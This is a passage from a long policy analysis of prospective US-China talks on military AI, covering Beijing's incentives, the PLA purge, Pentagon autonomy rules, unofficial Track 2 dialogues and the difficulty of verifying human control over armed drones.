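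That demand is hard to apply to military AI because nobody can count it, so Beijing can't ask the United States to reduce its AI to China's level. Beijing could still object that a limit on new systems would preserve the advantage of the U.S. military, which has already used AI in two campaigns.

A rule about conduct has much less of this effect. The Lima sentence on nuclear decisions doesn't stop the PLA from catching up in any capability, and a duty to report accidents would probably fall more heavily on the United States, which uses more of these systems in combat. China has also accepted a freeze before while it was behind. It says it conducted the fewest nuclear tests of any recognised nuclear power, yet it signed the test ban in 1996 although its weapons scientists wanted to keep testing.

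### Weapons the PLA has not built yet

PLA doctrine describes modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave the forces tanks, ships and aircraft, and "informatization" connected them through data networks. "Intelligentization", the stage now under way, means using AI to automate operations and help commanders decide. In its 2025 white paper, China said it would not enter an AI arms race but would pursue intelligentization according to its own security needs, which leaves it plenty of room to develop military AI.

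The PLA's published purchasing notices show what it wants AI to do. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, led by state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties. A later CSET study of thousands of requests for bids from the same two years found that the PLA wanted software to combine data from many sensors, speed up decisions and improve strikes. Some of it would draw on public information to advise on strategy, and some would help choose targets.

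Those researchers have since extended the work to three years of notices. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises their findings, which include drone swarms, deepfake tools, ship tracking and target recognition on land, at sea and in space. The PLA also buys commercial language models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found requests for tools built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in dozens of documents from about six months of 2025. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two US House committees cited a notice from that July for a cyber training range where DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack".

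A purchasing notice shows what an office wants, but the product may never work. The House committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. Some of this research also argues for a policy. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses the notices to support tighter chip controls. Even so, thousands of notices are good evidence of intent, and they help show which promises would hurt Beijing.

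A promise to keep a human in control would constrain the PLA very little, because decision-support software leaves a person to approve its advice. A rule that an officer must check every target separately would constrain it much more, because it would slow the process the PLA is paying to speed up. A verifiable limit would be harder still for Beijing to accept, because inspectors would have to look beyond military bases to some of those 1,560 suppliers, many of which presumably also have civilian customers.

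None of this is a reason for Beijing to avoid talking about accidents, since that would leave every programme intact. The Pentagon, which is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, would give up just as much as China by accepting such a limit.

### Officers with little to gain from candour

A PLA officer who tells an American that a Chinese system failed takes a personal risk, and the current purge has made that risk greater. The purge began in 2023 with the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. Li Shangfu, who had criticized the United States in Singapore that June, disappeared from public view in August, and the Party expelled him the following year. It expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, in October 2025. Investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli followed in January 2026.

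CSIS, the think tank that published Allen's commentary, counts more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). A Party meeting in October confirmed another 33 expulsions. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst, expects Xi to keep removing the generals' subordinates too, according to Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026). Even Zhong Shaojun, a confidant Xi had put in charge of watching for corruption at the Commission, lost his seat in the legislature in August.

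The announced charges against Zhang and Liu concern discipline, the law and damage to Xi's authority, not contact with foreigners. But when a purge spreads through personal connections, officers learn to avoid unusual contacts. Lim argues that the purge makes honest reporting dangerous even inside the PLA. Officers who exaggerate their readiness to their superiors are very unlikely to admit weaknesses to the Pentagon.

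The purge has also removed the people an American general would expect to talk to. Liu ran the Joint Staff, which plans operations and supplied part of China's team when the crisis working group first met in 2020. tportal's *Nešto se čudno događa u vrhu kineske vojske*, a Croatian account of Lim's article, says Liu's post was empty for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. It adds that only about a fifth of key posts were permanently filled and that acting officers held nearly half. The one remaining vice chairman, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline and never commanded troops in the field.

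This explains weak talks better than it explains a lack of talks. The PLA still sent officers to the maritime meetings and the crisis working group in 2026. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) also reports that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands by August. An officer who attends on orders and reads from an approved text is fairly safe. He becomes vulnerable when someone asks a question the text doesn't cover, which is also when an exchange about failed tests would become useful.

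Xi's interest may differ from his officers'. Victor Shih, a specialist on Chinese politics at the University of California, San Diego, told the Washington Post, in a report carried by Infobae, that hundreds of billions of dollars in purchases pass through the Commission each year, with ample opportunity for bribes. Fakti's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals* reports that the military was asking the public that month to report abuses in Rocket Force purchasing. Some of the secrecy around PLA systems could therefore be hiding bad equipment from Xi as well as from Washington. Soviet leaders reached a similar conclusion about their own generals before they accepted missile inspections. Xi could also order talks more easily than if the Commission were full, since almost nobody is left on it to object.

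### Talks that Beijing can call off

Beijing has often used military contacts to protest, which it can do only while it remains free to cut them. When it halted nuclear consultations in July 2024, Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. He said talks could continue if Washington respected China's "core interests" and created the necessary conditions, according to Arms Control Today's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*. On 15 October 2026, China's embassy in Washington set almost the same terms for arms control talks. Arms Control Today's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026) presents the Chinese complaint behind this position, that Americans criticise China for avoiding dialogue but never take its concerns seriously.

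Beijing signals satisfaction or displeasure by using hotlines or leaving them unused, according to the Jamestown Foundation's study of hotlines. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, China values negotiating crisis channels, because the negotiations help repair relations, more than it values having them in a crisis. A reliable AI hotline would need Chinese officers with standing permission to answer, so Beijing could not show displeasure by refusing a call when it most wanted to.

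It is doubtful that the signal achieves much. Beijing froze most high-level military contact for more than a year after Pelosi's visit, and Washington was still selling arms to Taiwan in 2024. Friendly summits may have done more. Trump said he discussed arms sales to Taiwan with Xi in May 2026, despite an American assurance to Taiwan dating from Ronald Reagan's presidency (Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026)). According to a Xinhua report in Global Times, Xi called in Shenzhen for closer coordination on AI and asked Washington to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence.

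Starting military AI talks would give Beijing something new to suspend. It would lose leverage only if it promised to keep the channel open whatever happened, or if the PLA itself came to depend on the talks.

### Which costs go with which talks

The table rates each cost for three kinds of activity. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and a Chinese general might well rate the costs differently.

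| Cost to Beijing | Agreeing on encounters or a crisis line | Describing tests and failures | Accepting a limit others can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposing weaknesses | Low | High | Highest |
| Making American patrols safer | High, if the subject is forces near China | Low | Low |
| Fixing the American lead | None | None | High for a cap, low for a rule on conduct |
| Giving up future weapons | None | None | High |
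| Risk to the officers involved | Low, with clear orders | High | High |
| Losing the option to suspend | High only if the line must stay open | Low | High, if checks must continue |

Any subject Beijing chose would have some drawback. Rules for drones near ships would reveal little, but Li Shangfu and Zhou Bo objected to exactly such rules. Talks about false alarms would avoid their objection but touch on nuclear warning and command, which the PLA presumably guards more closely than anything else. Officers in those talks would have to keep to general points, such as whether a person checks a warning against a separate sensor before passing it on.

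The worked example shows why the guardrails objection matters so much. Suppose talks limited to encounters reduce risk half as much, by 2 instead of 4, and cost 1 instead of 5. With the 2 for prestige and calmer relations, Beijing's payoff is 3 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 6, well above the 4.5 it gets by sending officials with no authority over the forces. If Beijing thinks safer American patrols would do another 2 of harm, the payoff falls to 4, and it does better to keep sending those officials. These figures are also invented, but they suggest that a narrow agenda won't be enough if the PLA sees American patrols as the real problem.

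### Would a narrower gap help?

If secrecy protects the weaker side, China should become more open as it grows stronger. Kardon predicted this in 2010, though he expected only selective openness. He had found Chinese officers who were beginning to see openness as useful. Luo Yuan, a PLA major general, remarked that the United States "practices transparency through wars", whereas China was transparent through exercises and parades.

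The prediction has come half true. The PLA displays far more than it used to, including the uncrewed vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft in its September 2025 parade. But its nuclear arsenal roughly tripled in six years without much more disclosure. *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (Arms Control Association, 2025) found that the 2025 white paper gave only a limited glimpse of the reasons for the build-up. China still has far fewer warheads than the United States, so its leaders may not yet feel strong enough to disclose more. They may also have found secrecy useful whatever the size of their arsenal.

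The gap in military AI is harder to measure than the gap in warheads, and China is trying to close it with methods it has reason to keep secret. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training their own systems on the outputs of American models. One PLA unit in Beijing used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. An officer who explained honestly how such a system works would give Washington a reason to tighten its restrictions.

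If the PLA caught up with the United States in military AI, it would probably worry less about revealing its weaknesses or locking in an American lead. Catching up would not resolve disputes over American patrols or Taiwan, or make officers feel safer speaking frankly. It would also give the PLA better weapons to lose under an agreement. The PLA might then be more willing to explain how it tests a drone swarm, but less willing to accept a limit on what the swarm may attack.

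## What does Washington want from talks, and what would it concede?

It is not clear that Washington is ready for the talks it has asked for, which makes Beijing's reluctance harder to criticise. Allen's account of the two requests reflects well on the Pentagon, and the requests had outside support. His CSIS commentary notes that in March 2021 a national commission on AI and security recommended that the Pentagon discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with the Chinese military. But no similar request has become public since Trump returned to office. The Americans who now discuss AI with China come from the Treasury and the trade representative's office, and neither they nor their Chinese counterparts command military forces.

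### What Americans hope to learn

Allen wrote that Washington knows very little about how seriously the PLA takes ethics in using AI, how well it tests its systems, or which procedures would prevent an accident. Some former officials also want to learn about weaknesses the US could exploit. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported a July speech by Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing. Chu said that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

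These two reasons conflict. Suppose American officers learned that a Chinese warning model mistakes a certain kind of glare for a missile launch. They would want the PLA to fix it at once, because the mistake could start a war. If they learned that a Chinese targeting program loses track of ships in heavy rain, they would probably keep quiet. A PLA officer can't tell which kind of weakness an American is asking about, and Chu's remarks are a good reason to assume it is the second.

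Washington could discuss how to respond to an accident without asking about weaknesses or requiring either side to explain how its software works. Writing for CNAS, Stokes and Remler asked what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, or when one country's drone ship hits the other's. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, gave a broader reason for talks in a DefenseScoop interview (2024) about an unofficial meeting with Chinese experts in Thailand. He thought autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command were too serious for the United States to pass up unofficial dialogues.

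Washington also has more credit to gain than it did in 2022, because it now votes against the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons that it once supported.

### Start with military AI, or sign nothing?

Stokes and Remler argued before the Beijing summit in May that military AI was the most tractable AI subject for the two governments, mainly because the others looked harder. Mistrust over COVID-19 and Beijing's use of AI against dissidents would complicate talks on misuse, and commercial rivalry would hinder talks about the industry. But neither government wants an accidental war. Stokes and Remler suggested that experts work out what the Lima promise on nuclear decisions means in practice, and that the talks then expand to conventional weapons.

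The governments instead started with misuse by hackers and terrorists and put trade negotiators in charge. Both fear war, but military AI is still not an easy subject if discussing it means describing their own forces. Stokes and Remler themselves noted that the Lima sentence took "a year of grinding diplomacy". They also wrote that China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, and that no further discussions had followed by early May.

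The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, welcomed talks in *AI Dialogue with China* but warned against signing anything. It gave two historical examples. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers, but Japan left the system in 1934 and built without limits after the others had spent years planning their navies around the treaty. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history. R Street concluded that a limit nobody can check favours whoever breaks it. AI is especially hard to check because counting a model's parameters doesn't reveal what it can do.

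The Soviet example supports this argument well, but the Japanese one is weaker. Japan left the naval treaties openly, and battleships take years to build, so its rivals had some warning. Coe and Vaynman count the treaties as a success for much the same reason. R Street praises the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow created with a 1963 memorandum. It objects mainly to binding limits, so it and CNAS agree on most next steps, including crisis channels and some common understanding about military AI.

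R Street also objected to the choice of negotiators. Like Singer, it faulted Beijing for sending diplomats to the Biden-era talks, and it thought Trump was repeating the mistake by choosing Bessent. It feared that finance officials would accept binding commitments because these look good after a summit. But so far Bessent has brought back from Shenzhen only an understanding that neither government has put in writing.

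### Do talks reward delay?

Stokes and Remler responded to unnamed critics who say that diplomacy encourages Washington to accommodate Beijing and that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China. They accepted that China's record on the 2015 hacking pledge was a reason for vigilance, but argued that American diplomats can also use talks to give firm warnings. They added that diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without accepting new limits, because the Pentagon already has a policy on military AI.

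Washington has kept up its pressure on chips as talks approached, which counts against critics' related worry that talking gives Beijing time because Washington holds back measures that might sour relations. On 15 September, five days before the New York talks, Bessent told a House committee that restricting other countries' access to advanced chips was important and accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). New chip restrictions followed three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The critics have a better case on Taiwan, since Trump said he had discussed arms sales to the island with Xi in May, but no public evidence connects that discussion to AI.

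Looking soft seems a fairly small political risk for Trump, who met Xi three times in 2026 and publicized each meeting. The risk could be larger for a president less known for being tough on China. Exposing intelligence is a more serious problem, because the Pentagon would be giving the PLA lessons from two campaigns and revealing its own failures.

### The rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. American diplomats explained in 2016 that its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

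Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example of how hard the directive can be to apply. A brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that its aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area and attack any tanks they find, the directive does not settle whether a person selected the targets. American officers would have trouble explaining to the PLA what human control means in such a case.

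On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the rules every year. He also replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and ordered a classified annex. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Stokes and Remler had described an established policy as an advantage in talks with Beijing, but Trump ordered the revision a month after they wrote.

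Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon how it would prevent friendly fire under the new rules. Gallego (2026) warned that American forces could lose access to foreign bases after an accident, which would give adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. China would be an obvious suspect in such a case, so a channel for reporting accidents would be useful to Washington too.

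Congress may impose stricter rules. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a framework that would require fail-safes, ways for operators to intervene and records of how systems select targets, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The framework would also prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and create a repository of failures and near misses, which could give American officials specific cases to report through an incident channel. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

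### Does the Pentagon follow its own guidelines?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's AI safeguards in October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, some of which identify targets. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with those principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

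Ten projects are a small sample, and some were in their early stages, but the staffing problem is clearer. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the office responsible for putting the principles into practice had filled three of its ten posts and that 29 of its 64 planned efforts were incomplete. A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

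In January, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Three American scholars whom Allen quoted in 2022 also thought slowness was the larger risk, but they considered it critical to take safety seriously. In talks, American officials would be asking the PLA for evidence of careful testing while their own department was cutting back on it.

### AI targeting in the war on Iran

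Just Security observed that in the American campaign against Iran, AI was automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon is fired. The Pentagon's best-known software for this is Maven, which identifies objects in images and video and points analysts to anything unusual. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made Maven a formal programme of record, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

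Software that proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon under the directive as long as an operator selects the target. But the operator's approval can mean very little if there are too many targets to review carefully. In a hypothetical case, ten officers who each review proposals for 12 hours a day could spend 12 minutes on each target if the software proposed 600 a day, but only one minute if it proposed 7,200. A human would have approved every strike in both cases.

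The *Defining Autonomy* paper recommends that the Pentagon extend its definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets without an operator. The paper is meant to help the United States adopt such software faster. If the Pentagon accepted the definition, American officials would at least have a policy on targeting software to discuss with the PLA.

The Iran campaign also makes talks riskier for Washington, because a Chinese delegation could question the Americans about past strikes, while the PLA has no comparable campaign to defend. China's defence ministry was already criticising American use of AI in March. Washington would find it hard to accept a minimum review time or a separate check on every target, because commanders want AI targeting software mainly for its speed.

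The administration has also resisted limits from an American company. In February 2026 it fell out with the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In June he told agencies to ensure that no company could prevent the use of AI systems that American forces depend on. This is only weak evidence about talks with Beijing, because a government that refuses a supplier's veto can still accept limits it has negotiated itself.

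### A new command and an old objection

The Pentagon hopes to launch its new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 but needs congressional approval (Weeks, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). Hegseth wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for 2027, up from roughly $226 million (Inside Government Contracts, *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare*, 2026).

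These plans make a cap on autonomous weapons very unlikely, but they don't prevent talks about accidents. The command might help such talks, because its four-star commander would be an obvious counterpart for a senior PLA officer. More autonomous systems near China would also mean more chances for one to malfunction there.

Hours before he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. Trump objects to worldwide rules that could slow American companies, and a limit on military AI agreed between two countries would not slow them. His position does rule out the UN-led approach that Beijing prefers,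 so any substantive agreement would probably have to be bilateral.

### Safeguards published without return

Allen complained that Beijing could read about American safeguards without offering anything in return, and this was still true in 2026. The June memorandum is public, and Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) analyzed it 19 days later. The general in charge of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group gave a public statement to the Senate in March. The GAO report may be more useful to the PLA than either the memorandum or the statement, because it describes where the safeguards are failing.

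The Pentagon reveals much less about particular weapons. In 2023 it would not comment on how the directive's review process applied to any of them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). When Trump ordered the revision in 2026, DefenseScoop found that the Pentagon was still disclosing little. The classified annex is another part of American policy that Beijing can't read.

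The table shows how much of this information Washington could use in a bargain.

| Information | Main reason it is public or secret | Could Washington trade it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders, contractors and allies need to know the rules | No, Beijing already has it |
| Audits and testimony | Congress oversees the Pentagon | Only by weakening that oversight |
| Reviews of particular weapons | They could reveal capabilities | Perhaps in general terms |
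| Test methods and lessons from failures | Much of it stays inside the armed forces | Yes, with officers who offer something similar |

Making disclosure conditional would therefore work mostly for information that isn't public yet, but it could still change Beijing's choice. In the worked example, with prestige from official meetings included, Beijing gets 4.5 from sending officials with no authority over the forces and 4 from engaging. If American officers shared test methods only with PLA officers who described their own, the information would need to be worth more than 0.5 to Beijing for engaging to be the better choice. If Beijing put the harm from exposure at 9 instead of 5, engaging would be worth 0, and the information would need to be worth more than 4.5.

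Washington also wants Chinese warning software to work, so it would make sense to share lessons about false alarms freely and bargain over the rest. However, deciding which lessons would also help a targeting program would be difficult.

### What Washington would probably give up

These are judgements about the present administration, based on what it has said and done.

| Possible concession | Likely? | Why |
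| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating that people decide on nuclear use | Yes | It matches the Lima statement and the Senate committee's draft |
| A duty to report serious military AI accidents | Possibly | Bessent has proposed incident alerts, but not specifically for armed forces |
| Explaining how it tests military AI | Only for something in return | The PLA would learn from American combat experience |
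| Human approval of every target | Unlikely | It would slow AI-supported targeting |
| A cap on autonomous weapons | Very unlikely | It conflicts with the new command and its budget |
| Relief from chip controls | Very unlikely | Washington kept them out of the September AI talks |

Washington could also include the Pentagon officials who handle China policy and weapons testing in its next AI delegation. This would not require a concession from Beijing or a change in any weapons programme, and the PLA would find it harder to claim that it had nobody to talk to. The administration has not announced any such plan.

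## What could the two sides agree on, and how would anyone know it was kept?

Sending the right officers would achieve little without detailed proposals to discuss, and most of those come from unofficial (Track 2) dialogues.

### Fourteen rounds of unofficial talks

The best documented of these dialogues is between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It grew out of a panel on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, and the two teams held their first round in Beijing that October. Fu Ying led the Chinese side. Her first American counterpart was John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings (not the Gregory Allen who disclosed the PLA's refusals). Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, later took over the American team. The Chinese side draws on nearly 30 experts. The two teams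 had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues.

For more than a year the participants published nothing. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said that privacy and shared dinners had built trust. Each team also wrote memos on how AI systems fail, which Meserole thought especially useful because a military that believes its rival doesn't understand these failures has an excuse to rush its own systems into service.

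Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon did something nobody intended, without saying whose weapon it was. Participants could discuss the accident without defending their own country. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The Chinese side also wrote some of the scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed which dangers worried it most.

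Fu and Allen (2020) gave the first public account in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The Chinese and American teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also discussed whether to put some targets or places off limits, and whether to forbid attacks that corrupt a rival's training data so that its weapons mistake civilian targets for military ones. The Chinese team suggested grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated.

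None of this binds either military. At the 2025 event, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak for either military, and that Washington had published its policies while the Americans were still waiting for comparable statements from the Chinese side.

### Did anything reach the governments?

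The best evidence that Track 2 dialogues influence policy concerns nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that by April 2024 both teams in one such dialogue had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use them. Biden and Xi endorsed the principle seven months later. The timing is consistent with the dialogue having had some influence, but Washington had already made a similar promise, so any influence was probably on Beijing. Qi wrote in the Tsinghua collection that Track 2 dialogues had had "tangible policy impact", but gave no example.

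The dialogue's contribution to the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 looks less impressive. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the dialogue with helping to prepare that meeting and describes the meeting as focused on military AI, but neither government's account of it mentions armed forces. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and takes part in the dialogue, called the official talks "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

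R. David Edelman, another American participant, told Hass that unofficial talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". That deniability also makes it hard to trace where an official idea came from.

### The same words with different meanings

The two teams found that they lacked shared definitions, so they started writing glossaries. The five recognised nuclear powers had taken ten years to publish a joint glossary of nuclear terms. The AI teams chose a quicker method, in which each wrote its own definitions and readers could compare them.

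Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) counts a weapon as an "autonomous weapon" even if an operator is watching and can override it. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) repeats the Chinese government's division into unacceptable weapons and acceptable ones, which stay under human control. A ship's automatic gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor supervises would be an autonomous weapon to the American experts, but the Chinese experts would presumably call it acceptable. If the two governments promised to report accidents with "unacceptable" or "autonomous" weapons without agreeing on what those words mean, they could disagree about whether a fault in this gun counted.

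The Chinese experts define "meaningful human control" more strictly than the Americans in one respect. They expect a person to confirm the target and then confirm again before the strike. The Americans ask for informed, conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training, but not a separate decision on each strike. Neither definition is official, and the Chinese experts note that the phrase isn't an official military term.

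The teams have since moved on to AI risks. At a round in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms and each team defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

### What 13 experts thought possible

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, published a survey in ChinaTalk of thirteen experts on twelve possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue. Kimmel took topics from news coverage and from a study by McGlynn, Ding and colleagues (2025) that compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents. Seven of the experts were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China. The other six took part in unofficial talks or worked on AI safety.

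Each expert rated every topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and on value, the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about the feasibility of nearly every topic.

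Four topics did best on feasibility and value combined:

- AI that helps people build chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Nuclear risk is the only topic that mainly concerns the two countries' own armed forces. Kimmel attributes its feasibility to an earlier agreement on the subject, which is probably most of the explanation. Diplomats could start from the Lima sentence, and neither government would have to cancel a weapons programme to repeat it. Former officials may also have had something quite modest in mind, given how quickly Beijing broke off the nuclear arms control talks.

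The survey is a rough guide. Kimmel found the experts through professional connections and referrals. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 2 to 4 would move the average by about 0.3. All the former officials were American, so their ratings reflect what Americans expect Beijing to accept.

### Six possible measures

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl replied to Sisson with eight proposed steps, chosen because they would not need a verifiable agreement first. The table combines several of them with limits on autonomous weapons, the hardest case, and its ratings are judgements.

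| Measure | Benefit | What each side exposes | How the other side could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed definitions | Fewer misunderstandings in a crisis | Almost nothing | Compare the published texts |
| Notice of AI incidents | An accident looks less like an attack | That a system failed, but not why | Partly, with its own sensors |
| Notice of exercises with drone swarms | An exercise looks less like preparation for war | Dates and places | Fairly well, by watching |
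| Exchange of testing practice | Fewer badly tested systems | Standards, and perhaps weak points | Poorly, because practice may differ from documents |
| Wider nuclear pledge | Less fear of losing control of nuclear forces | Nothing | Very poorly |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Fewer attacks that no person decided on | Software and plans for using it | Very poorly |

Advance notice of exercises looks like one of the better things the two sides could agree on. If the PLA announced that 200 drones would practise together off Fujian on a certain day, the United States could confirm much of that by satellite and aircraft without learning how the software works. Kahl also wants each side to tell the other afterwards what it learned about safety. Those reports would reveal more, and officers on both sides would probably keep them vague.

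For testing, Kahl suggests exchanging principles and documents that describe the process, but no code. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan would begin with "selective sharing", such as discussing incidents that are already public. Discussing public incidents would be an easy way to start, but it would give the PLA no new information, so it would do little to answer Gregory Allen's question about incentives.

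Kahl would widen the nuclear pledge by adding a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command and communications. The victim of an intrusion might discover it but would struggle to establish whether the attacker had used AI. The promise would also not cover hackers who did the same damage without AI. Sun would extend the Lima principle to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect, although he thinks Track 2 experts should first discuss which ones.

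James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event in October that arms control was not the right framework for AI at this stage, citing different views of the risks and a lack of data. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines. The lack of data also makes it hard to decide what to tackle first. Risk is normally calculated as probability multiplied by harm, but Sisson points out that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is. The two sides could instead count foreseeable scenarios, or start with whatever is closest to military use. Sun favours starting with technology that is nearly ready while watching for surprises.

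### Why human control is so hard to check

Suppose both governments promised that a person would approve every strike by an armed drone. The drone has a camera, a computer, a radio and a warhead. In supervised mode, its software finds a target, sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval. In unsupervised mode, it strikes without waiting for approval. An inspector could try several ways to find out which mode a military would use.

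1. The inspector could examine the drone. Its hardware is the same in both modes, and even the radio proves nothing, because an unsupervised drone also needs one for launch orders and navigation.
2. The inspector could read the software. This would show what was installed that day. It could also show how the drone recognises targets, which is what an enemy would need in order to fool it.
3. The inspector could record which version was installed and return later to see whether it had changed. But if loading new software took ten minutes per drone, 20 technicians could convert 960 drones in an eight-hour shift.
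4. The inspector could watch an exercise. Operators might approve every shot in the exercise and still switch modes in a war. Jamming would make this especially tempting, because a drone that has lost its radio link must either attack by itself or do nothing.
5. The inspector could ask for records of who approved each strike. The military under inspection would be the one keeping the records, and during a war it would have every reason to withhold them.

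The Chinese team's five levels of automation have the same problem, since a software update could move a drone from one level to another overnight. More broadly, Kahl adds that outsiders can't easily tell military AI from civilian AI, or a drone or satellite with AI on board from one without it. Nobody has an obvious software equivalent of the sensor that helped make missile inspections acceptable in the 1980s.

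Sun notes that in many systems the human role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". Even with perfect access, an inspector could confirm that an operator pressed a button but not that the operator had time to think.

A promise may be useful even if nobody can verify it in advance. Kahl proposes requiring a person to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as one aircraft intercepting another. A breach would become visible only when a drone fired, but each military could train its operators to follow one rule, and the victim of a breach could cite a specific promise. The rule would also be easier to keep than a wartime one, because patrols rarely have to fire within seconds.

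### A standing dialogue on incidents

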